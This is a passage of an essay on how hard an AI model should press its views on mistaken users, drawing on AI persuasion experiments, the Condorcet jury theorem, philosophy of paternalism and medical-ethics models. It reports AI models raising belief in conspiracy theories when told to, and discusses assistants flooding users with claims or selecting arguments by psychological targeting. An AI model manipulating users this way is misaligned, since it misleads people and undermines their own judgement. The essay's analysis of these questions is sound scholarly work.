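The truth had no consistent advantage outside the version that had to be accurate. The researchers also tested GPT-5.2, which mostly argued against the theory despite being told to promote it, so belief fell by 14 points.

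If an AI moves people about 12 points towards whichever side it argues, an observer can't tell from a 12-point shift which side was right. Neither a developer nor the assistant should treat a user's change of mind as confirmation that the assistant was right. Participants' ratings were also a poor guide to which side was right. In the first two experiments, they rated the arguments for the conspiracy as stronger, but across all four experiments, among conversations in which the AI followed its instructions, the AI that argued against the conspiracy got slightly better ratings.

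Arguing for the truth did have some advantages. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard arguments against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it. In the fourth, arguments against a theory also changed what people said they would post online much more than arguments for it did.

The instruction to be accurate made the biggest difference, cutting the effect of arguing for a conspiracy theory by about two-thirds and leaving the effect of arguing against one roughly unchanged. In about 15% of the conversations where the AI was supposed to promote the theory, it did not, and it often argued against the theory instead once it began listing accurate facts. When it did promote the theory, it had about 64% of its earlier effect.

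This is encouraging for developers who worry about an AI that lies when told to, but it is much less help with an AI that is sincerely wrong. The instruction works by making the model drop claims it can recognise as false. A mistaken assistant would treat its false claims as accurate and keep using them.

Accurate claims can also add up to a false impression. Even under the accuracy rule, the AI raised belief in conspiracies by nearly five points, which the researchers attribute to selective emphasis and missing context. The rent-cap user's letter could easily mislead in the same way, by truthfully reporting that controls slow the growth of rents in the homes they cover but leaving out everyone still looking for a home.

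### What a true belief is worth to the user

Users often benefit from true beliefs, but the benefit ranges from almost nothing for the flat-Earth user to avoiding a stroke for the blood-pressure user. The rent-cap user may gain nothing personally from understanding housing supply better, although the newspaper's readers might benefit.

How someone comes to hold a true belief also affects its value. A patient who understands why the drug matters can use that understanding when a friend recommends a different supplement next year. A patient who gave in because the assistant wouldn't drop the subject believes the same thing about the drug, but has learned little that would help them judge the friend's advice. Pressing may still be worthwhile if the alternative is a stroke. But if the user couldn't explain or defend the conclusion, the increase in belief that persuasion experiments measure overstates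 what they have gained.

### The same rule guides an AI that is wrong

A developer trains a general disposition into a model, which then applies it in millions of conversations. A model trained to press its case whenever it is confident will also do so when it is confidently wrong. Adding the condition that it must also be right wouldn't help, because the model would apply that condition using the same mistaken judgment.

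The developer therefore has to judge the rule by its results across all the cases in which the AI is confident. Suppose the AI is confident in 100 disputes and right in 90 of them. If pressing its case changes half of the users' minds, it corrects 45 people and misleads five. A restrained answer would state the disagreement and give evidence on request. If that persuades 30% of the users who were mistaken but only 10% of those who were right, because users who are right can more easily see what the AI has missed, it corrects 27 people and misleads one.

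Restraint here gives up 18 corrections to avoid misleading four people. It is the better rule only if misleading someone does at least four and a half times as much harm as correcting someone does good. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that the argument from policy doesn't by itself rule out pressing. The choice depends on how the harm compares with the good, and on whether restraint helps users hold their ground when they are right. If those users gave in to a plain statement as readily as mistaken users do, restraint would correct 27 people and mislead three, and the harm would have to be at least nine times the good.

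It isn't obvious that either threshold is met for the blood-pressure user. Wrongly stopping the drug could lead to a stroke, and wrongly resuming it could cause fainting and a serious fall. The policy argument is stronger when we consider other AI systems, because a rule that lets a confident assistant press its case would also cover badly calibrated models like Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and models whose developers have given them slanted views.

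The English philosopher John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people who suppress an opinion because they are sure it is false assume that they are infallible. He pointed out that earlier generations were just as sure of things that turned out to be wrong.

Mill anticipated the objection that everyone has to act on beliefs that might be mistaken. A government that refused to levy taxes or fight wars until it was infallible could never do either. An assistant held to the same standard would never warn anyone about anything. But an assistant that writes the menu without comment also acts on a fallible judgement, namely that the plan is safe enough or none of its business.

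Mill argued that we may act on an opinion because it has survived every opportunity to refute it, but that this does not entitle us to remove those opportunities. Our confidence is justified only while other people remain free to challenge it.

Mill's answer gives little reason to avoid persuasion, because he was writing about suppressing opinions, and an assistant that argues with a user suppresses nothing. In the same book he recommends reasoning with, persuading and even entreating people who are about to harm only themselves, which is much like step 4. But on his account, an opinion gains support from surviving criticism only if somebody actually criticises it, and a highly persuasive AI may not meet that condition. In Tomaino's experiments, people who thought they were talking to a chatbot argued back less, and nobody can check 37 factual claims in a 14-minute conversation. Winning an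 argument under those conditions is only weak evidence that the AI is right. A user who gets the main reason, and the full evidence if they want it, has a better chance of finding any flaw in the argument.

### A thousand users and one adviser

It also matters that many people use the same few assistants. Suppose 1,000 people answer the same yes-or-no question, each is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. About 700 will be right. The majority would be wrong only if at least 200 more people than expected made a mistake, and the chance of that is less than one in a trillion trillion trillion. This is an example of the jury theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785.

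If all 1,000 instead adopt the view of one AI that is right 95% of the time, they are all wrong together on one question in 20. The group is then far less reliable than before, even though the AI is much more reliable than any single member.

Each person is still more accurate when they follow the AI. Over 20 questions, the independent group would hold about 6,000 mistaken beliefs, and the group that follows the AI would hold 1,000. Whether individual or majority accuracy matters more depends on who makes the decision. A patient's treatment doesn't depend on a majority vote of other patients, so the blood-pressure user should care about individual accuracy. A rent cap is a collective decision, so the majority's accuracy matters a great deal.

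The argument depends mostly on the assumption that people make independent mistakes, which is clearly false. People read the same news, went to similar schools and find the same bad arguments appealing. Suppose a popular misconception means that only 30% of people are right on one question in ten, but they do slightly better on the rest, so their average is still 70%. The majority is then wrong on one question in ten, twice as often as the AI.

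Persuasion can then help or harm the majority. As rough stand-ins for pressing and restraint, take the 48% of opponents whom AI won over in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, and the 24% whom the least successful human group won over. The number of people out of 1,000 who end up with the right answer would then be:

| Situation | At the start | After pressing (48% won over) | After restraint (24% won over) |
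|---|---|---|---|
| Most people right, AI right | 700 | 844 | 772 |
| Most people right, AI wrong | 700 | 364 | 532 |
| Most people wrong, AI right | 300 | 636 | 468 |
| Most people wrong, AI wrong | 300 | 156 | 228 |

If the AI presses its view, the majority comes to share it, whereas restraint leaves the majority's view unchanged. If the majority is wrong on one question in ten and the AI on one in 20, pressing would halve how often the majority is wrong. The argument from scale therefore supports restraint only where the public is at least as reliable as the AI, or where an error spread by the AI would be harder to discover and undo than a popular misconception.

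There is some reason to think it would be harder. If each person had five such conversations with an AI that was wrong, and none of the effect faded, only about 27 of the original 700 people would still be right if the AI pressed its case, compared with about 178 if it held back. Restraint leaves more people able to notice the mistake, though it doesn't prevent drift toward the wrong view. In practice, most of the effect of a single conversation fades, so both figures are too pessimistic.

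Users also share only some of the AI's mistakes. Kelly and colleagues found that about half of the shortfall in their strict score came from questions a model got wrong every time, and the other half came from questions it got right only some of the time. On questions of the second kind, some users would get the right answer and others wouldn't. Errors about an individual are even less likely to be shared. If an assistant misjudges the blood-pressure user because it has never seen their readings, that mistake doesn't affect other patients, although a habit of ignoring side effects would.

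Asking a different company's AI may be a weaker safeguard than it looks, because different models can fail on the same questions. In one group of four related questions about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, and there were few errors on the other three. Across all groups where at least three models failed, the hardest version accounted for 61% of the wrong answers, compared with the 43% expected if each model's failures had fallen on a random version. These were elementary, mostly visual puzzles, and nobody has shown that models share errors to the same degree on medicine or housing policy.

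People and models, by contrast, tended to fail at different tasks. Human volunteers were least accurate on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. The models struggled to count objects in pictures, which people found easy. If that holds beyond puzzles, a user who disagrees with an assistant is a better check on it than a second assistant. That check is most valuable on a question like the rent cap, where voters decide together and the AI has less reason to be sure than it does about blood pressure or the shape of the Earth.

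## Whether good reasons can wrong the person who receives them

Some philosophers think that a user may have a complaint about being persuaded by an AI even when the user was mistaken, the AI showed them why, everything it said was true and relevant, and they could have disagreed. If so, even an assistant that never made mistakes would sometimes have a reason to hold back.

### The common view

Most discussions distinguish rational persuasion from manipulation and treat only manipulation as objectionable. El-Sayed and colleagues cite a survey of bioethics in which the standard view is that rational persuasion is "always permissible", because appealing to someone's reason respects them as an agent. They also quote the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that only the force of the better argument should matter in ideal deliberation. Manipulation is usually thought to be a *pro tanto*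 wrong, meaning it is wrong unless a stronger reason outweighs it. A manipulator may bypass someone's reason by influencing them in ways they don't notice, or counter it by stirring up a fear or desire that overrides their judgement.

Mill's approval of persuasion offers some support for this view. Cholbi (2016) notes that Mill contrasts persuasion with compulsion and control, which suggests that paternalism essentially involves moving people by non-rational means. If so, rational persuasion can't be paternalistic.

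On the common view, whether a message is acceptable depends on its content and method, regardless of who sends it, when, or whether anyone wanted it. This makes it hard to explain what could be wrong with step 4, where the assistant keeps arguing after the user has said that the decision is final. The fourth mention of strokes is as true as the first, so if there is something wrong with it, the fault must lie outside the argument.

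### Reasons given out of distrust

Tsai (2014), in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism*, looks for the fault in the persuader's attitude and in the effect on the other person's thinking. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Paternalism is objectionable when it shows distrust in a person's ability to look after their own good, or intrudes on a decision that is theirs to make.
2. People sometimes offer good reasons because they distrust the other person's ability to find and weigh the evidence.
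3. Offering the reasons can make that distrust plain.
4. It can also intrude, by getting in the way of thinking that the person was entitled to do alone.
5. Therefore, giving someone good reasons can be objectionable in the same way as other paternalism.

In Tsai's main example, which Galley (2026) discusses in *The Ethics of Persuasion*, Claire has a month to choose between offers from law schools and from PhD programmes in philosophy. Her father, Peter, thinks philosophy would be a serious mistake and doubts that she will consider everything she should. That same evening he presents her with income statistics, job-placement data and testimonials about how each profession treats women. He makes clear that he wants her to choose law, and he isn't open to changing his mind.

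Peter's information may all be accurate, and Claire may find some of it useful. But she has lost the chance to find out what she would have concluded by herself. Tsai thinks that some choices matter partly because they are our own, and that Peter has made this one less fully Claire's, whichever option she picks.

Premise 4 is the easiest to doubt, because Claire could set the statistics aside and think the question through later. Tsai compares the case to teaching philosophy, where a teacher may withhold their own view at first so that students can engage with the problem directly. Once students have heard the teacher's answer, they can't approach the question as if they hadn't. The comparison supports premise 4 when working out the answer is part of what the person values, as it may be for someone choosing a career. It gives less support when the person mainly wants to avoid a bad outcome,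 such as a stroke.

Tsai accepts some unasked advice. In a later chapter, *Paternalism and Intimate Relationships*, Tsai argues that close friends may intervene in ways that strangers may not. Friends share a history and have trusted each other with their weaknesses, so a friend's worry that we can't cope alone usually doesn't feel like an insult.

An assistant that remembers months of conversations may know more about a user's weaknesses than most of their friends do. Tsai concludes that such knowledge does not fully explain the special permission friends have. The relationship itself also matters, including the friends' vulnerability to each other. A user confides in an assistant, but the assistant doesn't confide in the user in the same sense, so by this standard it is closer to a well-informed stranger than to a friend.

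Tsai also thinks we feel less insulted by advice directed at everyone. A government official can say that Americans should save more money without offending anyone, while the same remark from an in-law may start a quarrel. An assistant acts more like the official if it gives the same short warning to everyone who plans to stop a prescribed drug, and more like the in-law if it instead brings up the user's past failures to stick to plans.

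### Whether the person wanted to hear the reasons

In *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect*, Davis (2017) agrees with Tsai that giving someone reasons can be objectionable, but disagrees about why. Davis thinks the central wrong is acting against the person's will.

In one variation on Claire's story, she asks Peter for everything he has on both careers, knowing that he thinks she is bad at decisions like this. He distrusts her as strongly and as obviously as before, but he is now doing what she asked. In another, a friend who greatly admires Claire's judgement keeps debating her options after she has said that she wants to think alone. The friend shows no distrust but is acting against her will. Objecting to the friend seems more natural than objecting to Peter, which favours Davis's explanation.

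That explanation also fits two of the conversations with an assistant. A flat-Earth user who says "prove me wrong" has agreed to hear arguments, while a blood-pressure user who says that the decision is final has declined to hear more. The explanation is harder to apply when the user hasn't yet expressed a wish. Someone who asks for a menu has neither invited nor refused a warning, and even asking "May I tell you why the supplement concerns me?" conveys much of the warning. The assistant can therefore hardly learn what the user wants without plainly stating its disagreement once.

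Consent probably can't explain everything. Tsai's later chapter points out that people who become friends seldom agree to let each other interfere in their lives, yet a good friend will sometimes do so. If Davis is right about unwelcome reasons in general, something must explain why a friend's unwelcome advice is often acceptable.

Consent can remove the disrespect in persuading someone, while good results can only outweigh it. Marshall's *Political Persuasion is Prima Facie Disrespectful* draws this distinction. If someone gives fully informed consent to being persuaded by any means, there may be no disrespect left. A persuader who lies to prevent a disaster may be justified, but the person lied to still has some grounds for resentment and may be owed an apology. Similarly, a patient whom an assistant wore down until they went back to their tablets might be healthier for it and still have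 a fair complaint.

### How much distrust is too much

Bondy (2024) challenges Tsai's account in *Can Rational Persuasion Be Epistemically Paternalistic?*. Bondy argues that if rational persuasion is ever paternalistic, it is *epistemically* paternalistic, because it would be interfering with someone's inquiry. Bondy also argues that Peter's behaviour falls short of ideal rational persuasion, which would make it poor evidence against persuasion done well.

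Peter's closed mind is an obvious shortcoming. Galley emphasizes it because someone who offers reasons but refuses to consider any in return isn't treating the other person as an equal. Galley also points out that each of Tsai's three conditions comes in degrees. Suppose Peter thinks only that Claire may have missed a particular article. He mentions it tentatively, says that the choice is hers and listens to her answer. He still slightly distrusts her research, conveys that distrust and interrupts her thinking, but few people would blame him.

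This is a strong reply, because we only correct people who we think have got something wrong, so if any distrust were objectionable, all correction would be. But the reply doesn't refute Tsai's conclusion about people who behave as Peter originally did. It also suggests what to look for, such as how broad the distrust is and whether the persuader would listen to an answer.

Distrust can also lead someone to say nothing. In Galley's own example, David, a professor travelling to lecture on vaccine misinformation, stops at a diner and meets Rebecca, a pregnant waitress. She plans to refuse all vaccines for her child because she thinks the government has falsified the science. David is about to present the evidence against this belief to students and academics, but he doesn't mention it to Rebecca because he considers her incapable of weighing it. Galley argues that this silence is itself paternalistic,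 since David has replaced her judgement about what she can understand with his own.

Galley objects to David's reason for keeping quiet. The objection wouldn't apply if he were short of time or just wanted to drink his coffee. The argument covers moral and political beliefs, but it extends naturally to other subjects. Galley notes that people tend to see flat-Earthers as deluded, perhaps beyond help, and an assistant that humoured a flat-Earther for that reason would treat that person as David treated Rebecca. Tsai's worry about distrust therefore can't support a general rule of silence.

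### Sound arguments that mislead

Defenders of rational persuasion risk winning this dispute by definition. If they treat every fault in a persuader as a sign that the persuasion wasn't ideal, then ideal persuasion can never wrong anyone, but we learn nothing about the arguments people actually make.

*Wrongful Rational Persuasion Online* (Mitchell and Douglas, 2024) uses a narrow definition that even defenders of rational persuasion should accept. One person rationally persuades another if they bring the other to adopt an attitude, do so only by giving reasons for it, succeed because the other recognises at least some of those reasons, and intend all of this. Threats, bribes and subliminal images don't count. Nor does it count if you phone someone to say that their old handset is insecure, and they decide to replace it only because they notice how bad the line is.

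Mitchell and Douglas then list five features that can make an influence wrong. It may interfere with someone's autonomy, lead them into a mistake, treat them as less than an equal, or harm them. It may also come from someone who lacks the standing to exert it. They argue that persuasion can meet their definition and still have any of these features.

In their clearest example, Daphne knows that a shop has closed unexpectedly but wants Charles to believe that it is open. She tells him that it normally opens at this hour, that the sign in the window says so, and that today is a weekday. Each claim is true and is a real reason to think that the shop is open. Charles naturally concludes that it is, and walks there for nothing. Daphne has deceived him even though she gave him only good reasons.

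Standing is about whose place it is to speak. In one example, Bertha has just learned that she is pregnant and is unsure whether to have an abortion. Alice, an acquaintance, has strong views and good arguments, which she offers unasked. Mitchell and Douglas think Alice may wrong Bertha by speaking too early, before Bertha has had time to think, or too late, after she has made up her mind. In their view, late persuasion is even more disrespectful, because it implies that Bertha has already chosen badly. It may also leave her doubting her ability to make decisions.

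This gives the blood-pressure user a complaint against an assistant that keeps pressing the subject. However, someone who has stopped taking tablets can start again tomorrow, whereas Bertha's choice soon becomes irreversible. The assistant would have a good reason to raise the subject again if new evidence appeared next month, but not to repeat the same evidence ten minutes later.

According to Mitchell and Douglas, the internet makes these wrongs worse because it holds so much material, reaches many people quickly, lets persuaders target precise audiences and makes users less inhibited. An algorithm might predict that Bertha is pregnant and show her Alice's arguments, delivered by a celebrity she feels she knows. Mitchell and Douglas leave open whether software can commit these wrongs, since they assume it has no intentions. For a chatbot, much of the responsibility would then fall on the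 developer, who decides how forcefully it argues even though nobody at the company chooses the particular argument.

Marin (2024), in *Toxic Online Environments are what Makes Rational Persuasion Become Wrongful*, replies that the main problem is the environment. Someone looking for a healthier diet will find opposing camps that disagree about which blood fats matter most, each citing scientific studies. A layperson can't judge which studies are stronger, so they may follow whichever camp they read first. This can happen even if nobody behaves badly. A persuader therefore can't assume that people can compare the reasons they receive.

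Daphne knows that her conclusion is false, but *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* (Breakey, 2023) considers persuaders who sincerely believe theirs. Anna and Bob are discussing abortion, and Anna knows some facts about fetal development that would make Bob doubt her position. She leaves them out because she thinks he would draw the wrong conclusion from them. Breakey calls this *rational manipulation*. It requires that Anna is trying to persuade Bob of something she considers true and justified, that she deliberately withholds true evidence because it might mislead him, and that Bob has no compelling reason to expect her to do so.

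Bob thinks he is hearing an honest case and deciding for himself, but Anna has decided what he can be trusted to know. Her method works only if he doesn't find out about it, so it fails what Breakey calls a "sunlight test".

The definition allows ordinary argument. Anna can put her strongest points first and, if time is short, leave out weaker ones. But putting the awkward facts only in the small print, so that Bob will miss them, still fits the definition. Bob would have no complaint if Anna were a salesperson or a lawyer, because he would expect a one-sided case. Someone who asks an assistant whether a supplement works presumably expects an honest account, not a sales pitch.

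Breakey accepts that the importance of true beliefs might justify Anna in rare, urgent cases with very high stakes, but not in ordinary life. The belief she produces is also fragile. Suppose an assistant persuades the blood-pressure user without admitting that a few supplements slightly lower blood pressure readings. If the user later reads this in a magazine, they may abandon the conclusion and stop trusting the assistant about anything else.

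### Evidence kept from juries

Rational manipulation is one form of epistemic paternalism. The philosopher Alvin Goldman, writing in 1991, used that term for cases where people who control information substitute their own judgement for the audience's to bring the audience closer to the truth. He started from the principle that people who control evidence should pass on everything relevant that they can easily provide. Courts regularly depart from this principle. For example, a judge may keep jurors from hearing about a defendant's past crimes or bad character because jurors are likely to give such facts too much weight.

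Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij's 2013 book defends epistemic paternalism, which he defines as interfering with how someone inquires, without consulting them, to improve their beliefs.

On these definitions, whether arguing with someone counts as epistemic paternalism depends largely on whether they want to hear the argument. An assistant that answers a request for evidence gives the user more to consider and leaves the judgment to them. If it keeps returning to a subject the user has closed, it interferes with how they want to inquire, against their stated wishes. Step 4 can therefore meet Ahlstrom-Vij's conditions even if the assistant withholds nothing.

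The jury example shows that epistemic paternalism can be acceptable, but the conditions in a court are unusual. Unlike Bob, who doesn't know that Anna is filtering anything, jurors know that rules of evidence exist. Breakey thinks most jurors would agree to these rules because they want to reach a just verdict.

Ahlstrom-Vij argues that interfering with inquiry doesn't threaten personal autonomy in cases like these, because people want the beliefs only as a means to something else, such as a correct verdict or a safe medicine. Breakey replies that this depends on whether the person in question values thinking for themselves, and that most people do. The blood-pressure user may care about the supplement only as a way to stay well, while the flat-Earth user may enjoy investigating the Earth's shape for its own sake. On Breakey's view, interfering with inquiry could then intrude more on the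 flat-Earth user, even though that user's belief is much less reasonable.

### The argument from epistemic autonomy

These accounts suggest a general argument for restraint:

1. People have a claim to form their beliefs by their own reasoning.
2. Persuasion goes against that claim if it changes a belief in a way that the person can't examine, or continues after they have closed the subject.
3. An AI that uses its full persuasive power on a mistaken user does at least one of these.
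4. Going against the claim is wrong unless the person has consented or something more important is at stake.
5. Therefore, without consent or high stakes, an AI should not use its full persuasive power on a mistaken user.

The first premise doesn't require people to work everything out alone. Breakey describes epistemic autonomy as weighing what others tell us, for example by asking whether they are trustworthy and whether what they say makes sense. A patient who trusts a pharmacist for good reasons is still using their own judgement.

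A natural objection is that a misinformed person is already less autonomous. Charles wants to buy something, so he isn't really getting his way when he walks to a closed shop. In *On Liberty*, Mill gives the similar case of a man about to cross a bridge that he doesn't know is unsafe. If there is no time to warn him, Mill says, we may pull him back without infringing his liberty, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. The blood-pressure user doesn't want a stroke either, so if they wrongly believe that the supplement protects them, correcting that belief helps them get what they want.

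This is a convincing objection to silence, but it doesn't justify persuasion in every case. Suppose there were a drug that gave people true beliefs about blood pressure, and someone slipped it into the user's tea. The user would be better informed, but this wouldn't respect their autonomy, so how a person comes to be informed must matter too. Breakey borrows a distinction from the philosopher David Godden, who points out that an intervention can improve someone's epistemic *situation*, by giving them a true belief, while weakening their epistemic *agency*, their capacity to reason well themselves.

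Mill's example also gives limited support, because he allows force only when the bridge is certainly unsafe and there is no time for a warning. If there is only a risk, he thinks we should warn the man and let him decide. A user who plans to stop their tablets on Monday has time to hear a warning and ask questions about it.

The objection also no longer applies once the user has understood the warning. Suppose they know that nobody has shown that the supplement prevents strokes, but still prefer it because the tablets make them dizzy. They may be choosing badly, but they are no longer misinformed about the evidence. Repeating the warning could improve their autonomy only if they had missed or misunderstood something. An assistant that suspected this could ask what they had understood from its answer, which would be more useful than repeating it.

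The remaining premise, premise 3, is too strong as stated. If a user asks for the evidence and the most persuasive answer is short, clear and balanced, the assistant can use its full persuasive ability without violating anyone's claim. Whether the premise holds more generally depends on how an AI's persuasive power works, and two ways of using that power are hard to classify.

### Two hard cases

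In the case of *the flood*, an assistant gives the user 40 claims in a few minutes. All are true and relevant, but nobody could check them that quickly. Much of AI's measured advantage in persuasion similarly comes from the amount of information it supplies.

In the case of *the selected argument*, an assistant uses what it knows about the user's psychology to predict which true arguments will move them, and presents only those. The accounts above seem to have the following implications:

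| Account | Does it condemn the flood? | Does it condemn the selected argument? |
|---|---|---|
| El-Sayed and colleagues | If the sheer number of claims does the persuading | If the selection exploits a bias or weakness |
| Tsai | If it comes unasked, from distrust | Unclear, because the user may never notice the distrust |
| Davis | If it is against the user's will | If it is against the user's will |
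| Mitchell and Douglas | If it makes the case look stronger than it is | If the assistant selects for effect and leaves out relevant points |
| Breakey | If it buries contrary evidence | If it leaves out contrary evidence |
| Argument from autonomy | If the user can't examine what changed their mind | If the user doesn't know about the selection |

Whether giving the user 40 claims counts as rational persuasion or manipulation depends mostly on what changes the user's mind. If one of the claims answers the question that was bothering them, the assistant has rationally persuaded them by any definition. If the number of claims impresses them, they are relying on a rule of thumb, and El-Sayed and colleagues count exploiting such rules as manipulation if it is likely to make people's decisions worse. The user and the assistant may both be unable to tell which happened.

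The number of facts supporting a claim is sometimes a good guide to how strong the case is. Someone who lists 40 true facts in favour of a round Earth gives an accurate impression. But a skilled writer could probably list 40 true facts on either side of the rent-cap debate, so there the length of the list gives the user little evidence of the case's strength. Mitchell and Douglas give the example of a campaigner who collects every piece of real evidence against human-caused climate change. This evidence is weak compared with the evidence on the other side, but it may look impressive to a layperson. They cite an experiment in which participants learned that 97% of climate experts accept human-caused climate change, and also saw a petition against it signed by 31,000 supposed scientists. The effects of the two roughly cancelled out.

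Flooding a user with claims is therefore most objectionable when the number of claims misrepresents the balance of evidence. A user's request for evidence doesn't fully excuse it, because someone who asks why the tablets matter probably hasn't agreed to receive more than they can take in. An assistant can avoid much of the problem by saying which two or three claims matter most and what the best evidence against them is.

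The selected argument is harder to judge because all good communicators adapt to their listeners. A teacher chooses examples that a particular pupil will understand, and few people would call that manipulation. Mitchell and Douglas discuss the philosopher Claudia Mills's example of a politician who talks about jobs to conservative workers and about gay rights to a gay and lesbian group, and avoids telling either audience about policies it would dislike. Mills thinks this is acceptable because a speaker can't cover everything. Mitchell and Douglas disagree because the politician chooses topics by what will win votes, not by what matters most to the audience.

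Their distinction helps with the step 5 reply to the blood-pressure user. A careful adviser might also mention the father's stroke, but this assistant would have left it out if it had predicted that mentioning the stroke would have no effect on the user. Breakey's definition doesn't cover the reply, because the trial results that the reply leaves out support the assistant's side. The definition would cover a reply that left out the small benefit of some supplements so that the user wouldn't give it too much weight.

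On Tsai's account, persuasion is paternalistic if it meets three conditions, one of which is that the persuader conveys distrust. An assistant's well-chosen argument may convey only warmth and so not meet that condition. The argument could still be paternalistic, because the conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Tsai's account therefore doesn't settle such cases, and a user's feeling of being respected is poor evidence that the assistant respects them.

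Marshall's work explains why even a considerate persuader may be tempted to choose arguments selectively. People often hold on to political beliefs partly for personal reasons, such as staying close to their friends, and pride themselves on having reached those beliefs by good reasoning. The same may be true of a user who believes the Earth is flat and whose friends all believe it too. An assistant that ignores the friendships is insensitive. If it says "you believe this because your friends do", it insults the user's intelligence. If it quietly chooses arguments that make it easier to disagree with the friends, it treats the user's attachments as what Marshall calls "psychological puppet strings". Marshall still favours persuasion, and thinks it can be justified even when it involves some disrespect.

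Targeting also makes omissions harder to discover. In a separate article, Mitchell argues that choosing who sees which argument can mislead people even if every argument is good. The politician's two audiences could at least compare what they were told, but a user talking privately to an assistant has no easy way to learn what it would have said to someone else.

Consent can change the verdict on selection more than anything else can. El-Sayed and colleagues note that many people willingly use persuasive services to lose weight or learn a skill. A patient could tell an assistant, "Use whatever true arguments will keep me taking these tablets, including what you know about my family." The step 5 reply would then be part of a service the patient had asked for. Agreeing to a chatbot's general terms of use wouldn't have the same effect, because the patient wouldn't know what they were accepting.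 The patient can also withdraw consent, so the assistant should normally stop when told to. It is much less clear what it should do if the patient had told it beforehand to ignore such a request.

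## What medical ethics says about persuading patients

Doctors had to decide how hard to press a mistaken person long before AI developers did. A doctor usually knows more than the patient about what a treatment will do, but the patient decides whether to have it, and patients regularly refuse treatments that would help them. Medical ethicists have worked out fairly specific rules for this situation, though they still disagree about several.

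### From orders to informed consent

*New Dimensions in Patient–Physician Interaction* describes how, for much of the twentieth century, doctors made the decisions and patients went along with them, sometimes against their own inclinations. *Four Models of the Physician-Patient Relationship* (Emanuel and Emanuel, 1992) dates the legal change in the United States to a 1972 case, *Canterbury v. Spence*. Until then, a physician-based standard determined what doctors had to disclose. The *Canterbury* court based the standard on what the patient needed to know. It held that patients should decide for themselves where their interests lie, and that they need some knowledge of the alternatives and hazards to do so.

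Informed consent therefore bars a doctor from treating a competent adult who refuses, and also from leaving that adult uninformed. A doctor who heard the blood-pressure user's plan and handed over a diet sheet without mentioning strokes would be leaving the decision to the patient without giving them the information they need to make it. But the duty to inform doesn't settle whether the doctor may go on to argue with the patient.

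Plato thought a good doctor should persuade patients, and he saw persuasion as the way to treat them as free people. In a passage of the *Laws* that Emanuel and Emanuel quote, a doctor who treats slaves gives brusque orders and explains nothing. A doctor who treats free men discusses the illness with the patient and his friends, learns from them, and prescribes nothing until he has persuaded the patient.

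### Four ways to answer the same patient

Emanuel and Emanuel describe four models of how doctors and patients should deal with each other. The models differ mainly in what they assume about the patient's values. They illustrate them with a woman who has breast cancer, but the blood-pressure user might hear something like this:

| Model | Assumption about the patient's values | What the doctor might say |
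|---|---|---|
| Paternalistic | Doctor and patient share the same objective values | "Stay on the tablets. They're the best protection you have, and I've booked you a check-up for Thursday." |
| Informative | The patient has fixed values and knows them | "Here is what trials have found about the tablets and the supplement, including side effects and what we don't know. Tell me which you want." |
| Interpretive | The patient's values are unclear or in conflict | "You hate feeling like a patient, but you also want to stay independent. A single daily tablet might suit both. Have I understood you?" |
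| Deliberative | The patient's values can change through discussion | "I think you should stay on them. I see why the daily reminder bothers you, but I'd put avoiding a stroke first. It's your decision." |

The paternalistic doctor in this scheme selects the information that will encourage the patient to agree, rather than using force. This approach closely resembles the rational manipulation that Breakey describes. Emanuel and Emanuel think it is justified in emergencies, when delaying treatment to get consent could do irreversible harm. If a user describes the symptoms of a stroke, an AI assistant could reasonably just tell them to call an ambulance.

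Emanuel and Emanuel reject the informative model as an ideal, though it looks the safest for an AI assistant. Under this model, the doctor supplies facts and keeps quiet about everything else. The doctor can't even make a recommendation, and the model assumes that patients know what they want, which is often false. People also have second-order desires, or desires about their own desires. Someone may want to stop taking tablets and also wish that they minded the tablets less. Emanuel and Emanuel argue that autonomy includes the ability to reflect on such wishes and revise them, and that people often need someone to talk to to do this.

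Emanuel and Emanuel prefer the deliberative model, in which the doctor acts like a friend or teacher and tries to persuade the patient that some health-related values are worthier than others. Doctors already do this when they urge a smoker to quit. But a patient might object that they came for treatment, not moral discussion, and that the advice will depend on which doctor they see. Emanuel and Emanuel reply that patients often choose doctors partly for their values, as when a pregnant woman looks for an obstetrician who orders few prenatal tests.

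"Four Models of the Physician-Patient Relationship", the best-known defence of persuasive doctors, sets limits on persuasion. The doctor may discuss only values that bear on the illness, may persuade but not coerce, and needs to know the patient, which takes a good deal of time. Where doctor and patient will meet only once, as in a walk-in centre, the paper accepts that the informative model, in which the doctor provides the facts and the patient decides, may be the right one. Many conversations with an assistant are like a visit to a walk-in centre. By the same reasoning, an assistant would have much less room to argue about values with a new user than with someone whose history it remembers.

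### The case for persuading patients

In 1995 the philosopher Julian Savulescu proposed an approach called "rational non-interventional paternalism". Doctors should form a view of what is best for the patient, all things considered, and argue for it rationally, but they should not impose it. Savulescu's reasoning runs roughly like this:

1. Practising medicine involves value judgements, so a doctor can't act as a pure provider of facts.
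2. Patients sometimes misjudge what is valuable, and a choice based on such a mistake can fail to express their autonomy.
3. A doctor who respects autonomy should therefore judge what the patient ought to do, and say so with reasons.
4. The patient still decides.

The label "non-interventional paternalism" is confusing because the view involves no interference in the usual sense. Savulescu later called a similar view "liberal rationalism". *Unexpected Complications of Novel Deep Brain Stimulation Treatments*, which Savulescu co-wrote, adds that both doctor and patient can be wrong about questions of value. The doctor therefore has to be open to being persuaded by the patient. *Doctors as Appointed Fiduciaries* (2022) argues that a patient may want to hear the doctor's opinion because doctors, unlike most relatives, have seen how illness affects many people, emotionally as well as medically.

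Madder, an anaesthetist, objects in *Existential autonomy* that patients are fully autonomous only if they make their own decisions, so doctors should say which course is *medically* best and then help patients choose. The difference between the two positions is small but matters a great deal for an assistant. General evidence supports the medical judgement that the tablets protect the person better than the supplement. But whether the person should stay on the tablets, all things considered, also depends on how dizzy the tablets make them, what work they do, and how much they mind the dizziness, and the assistant in our example knows none of this.

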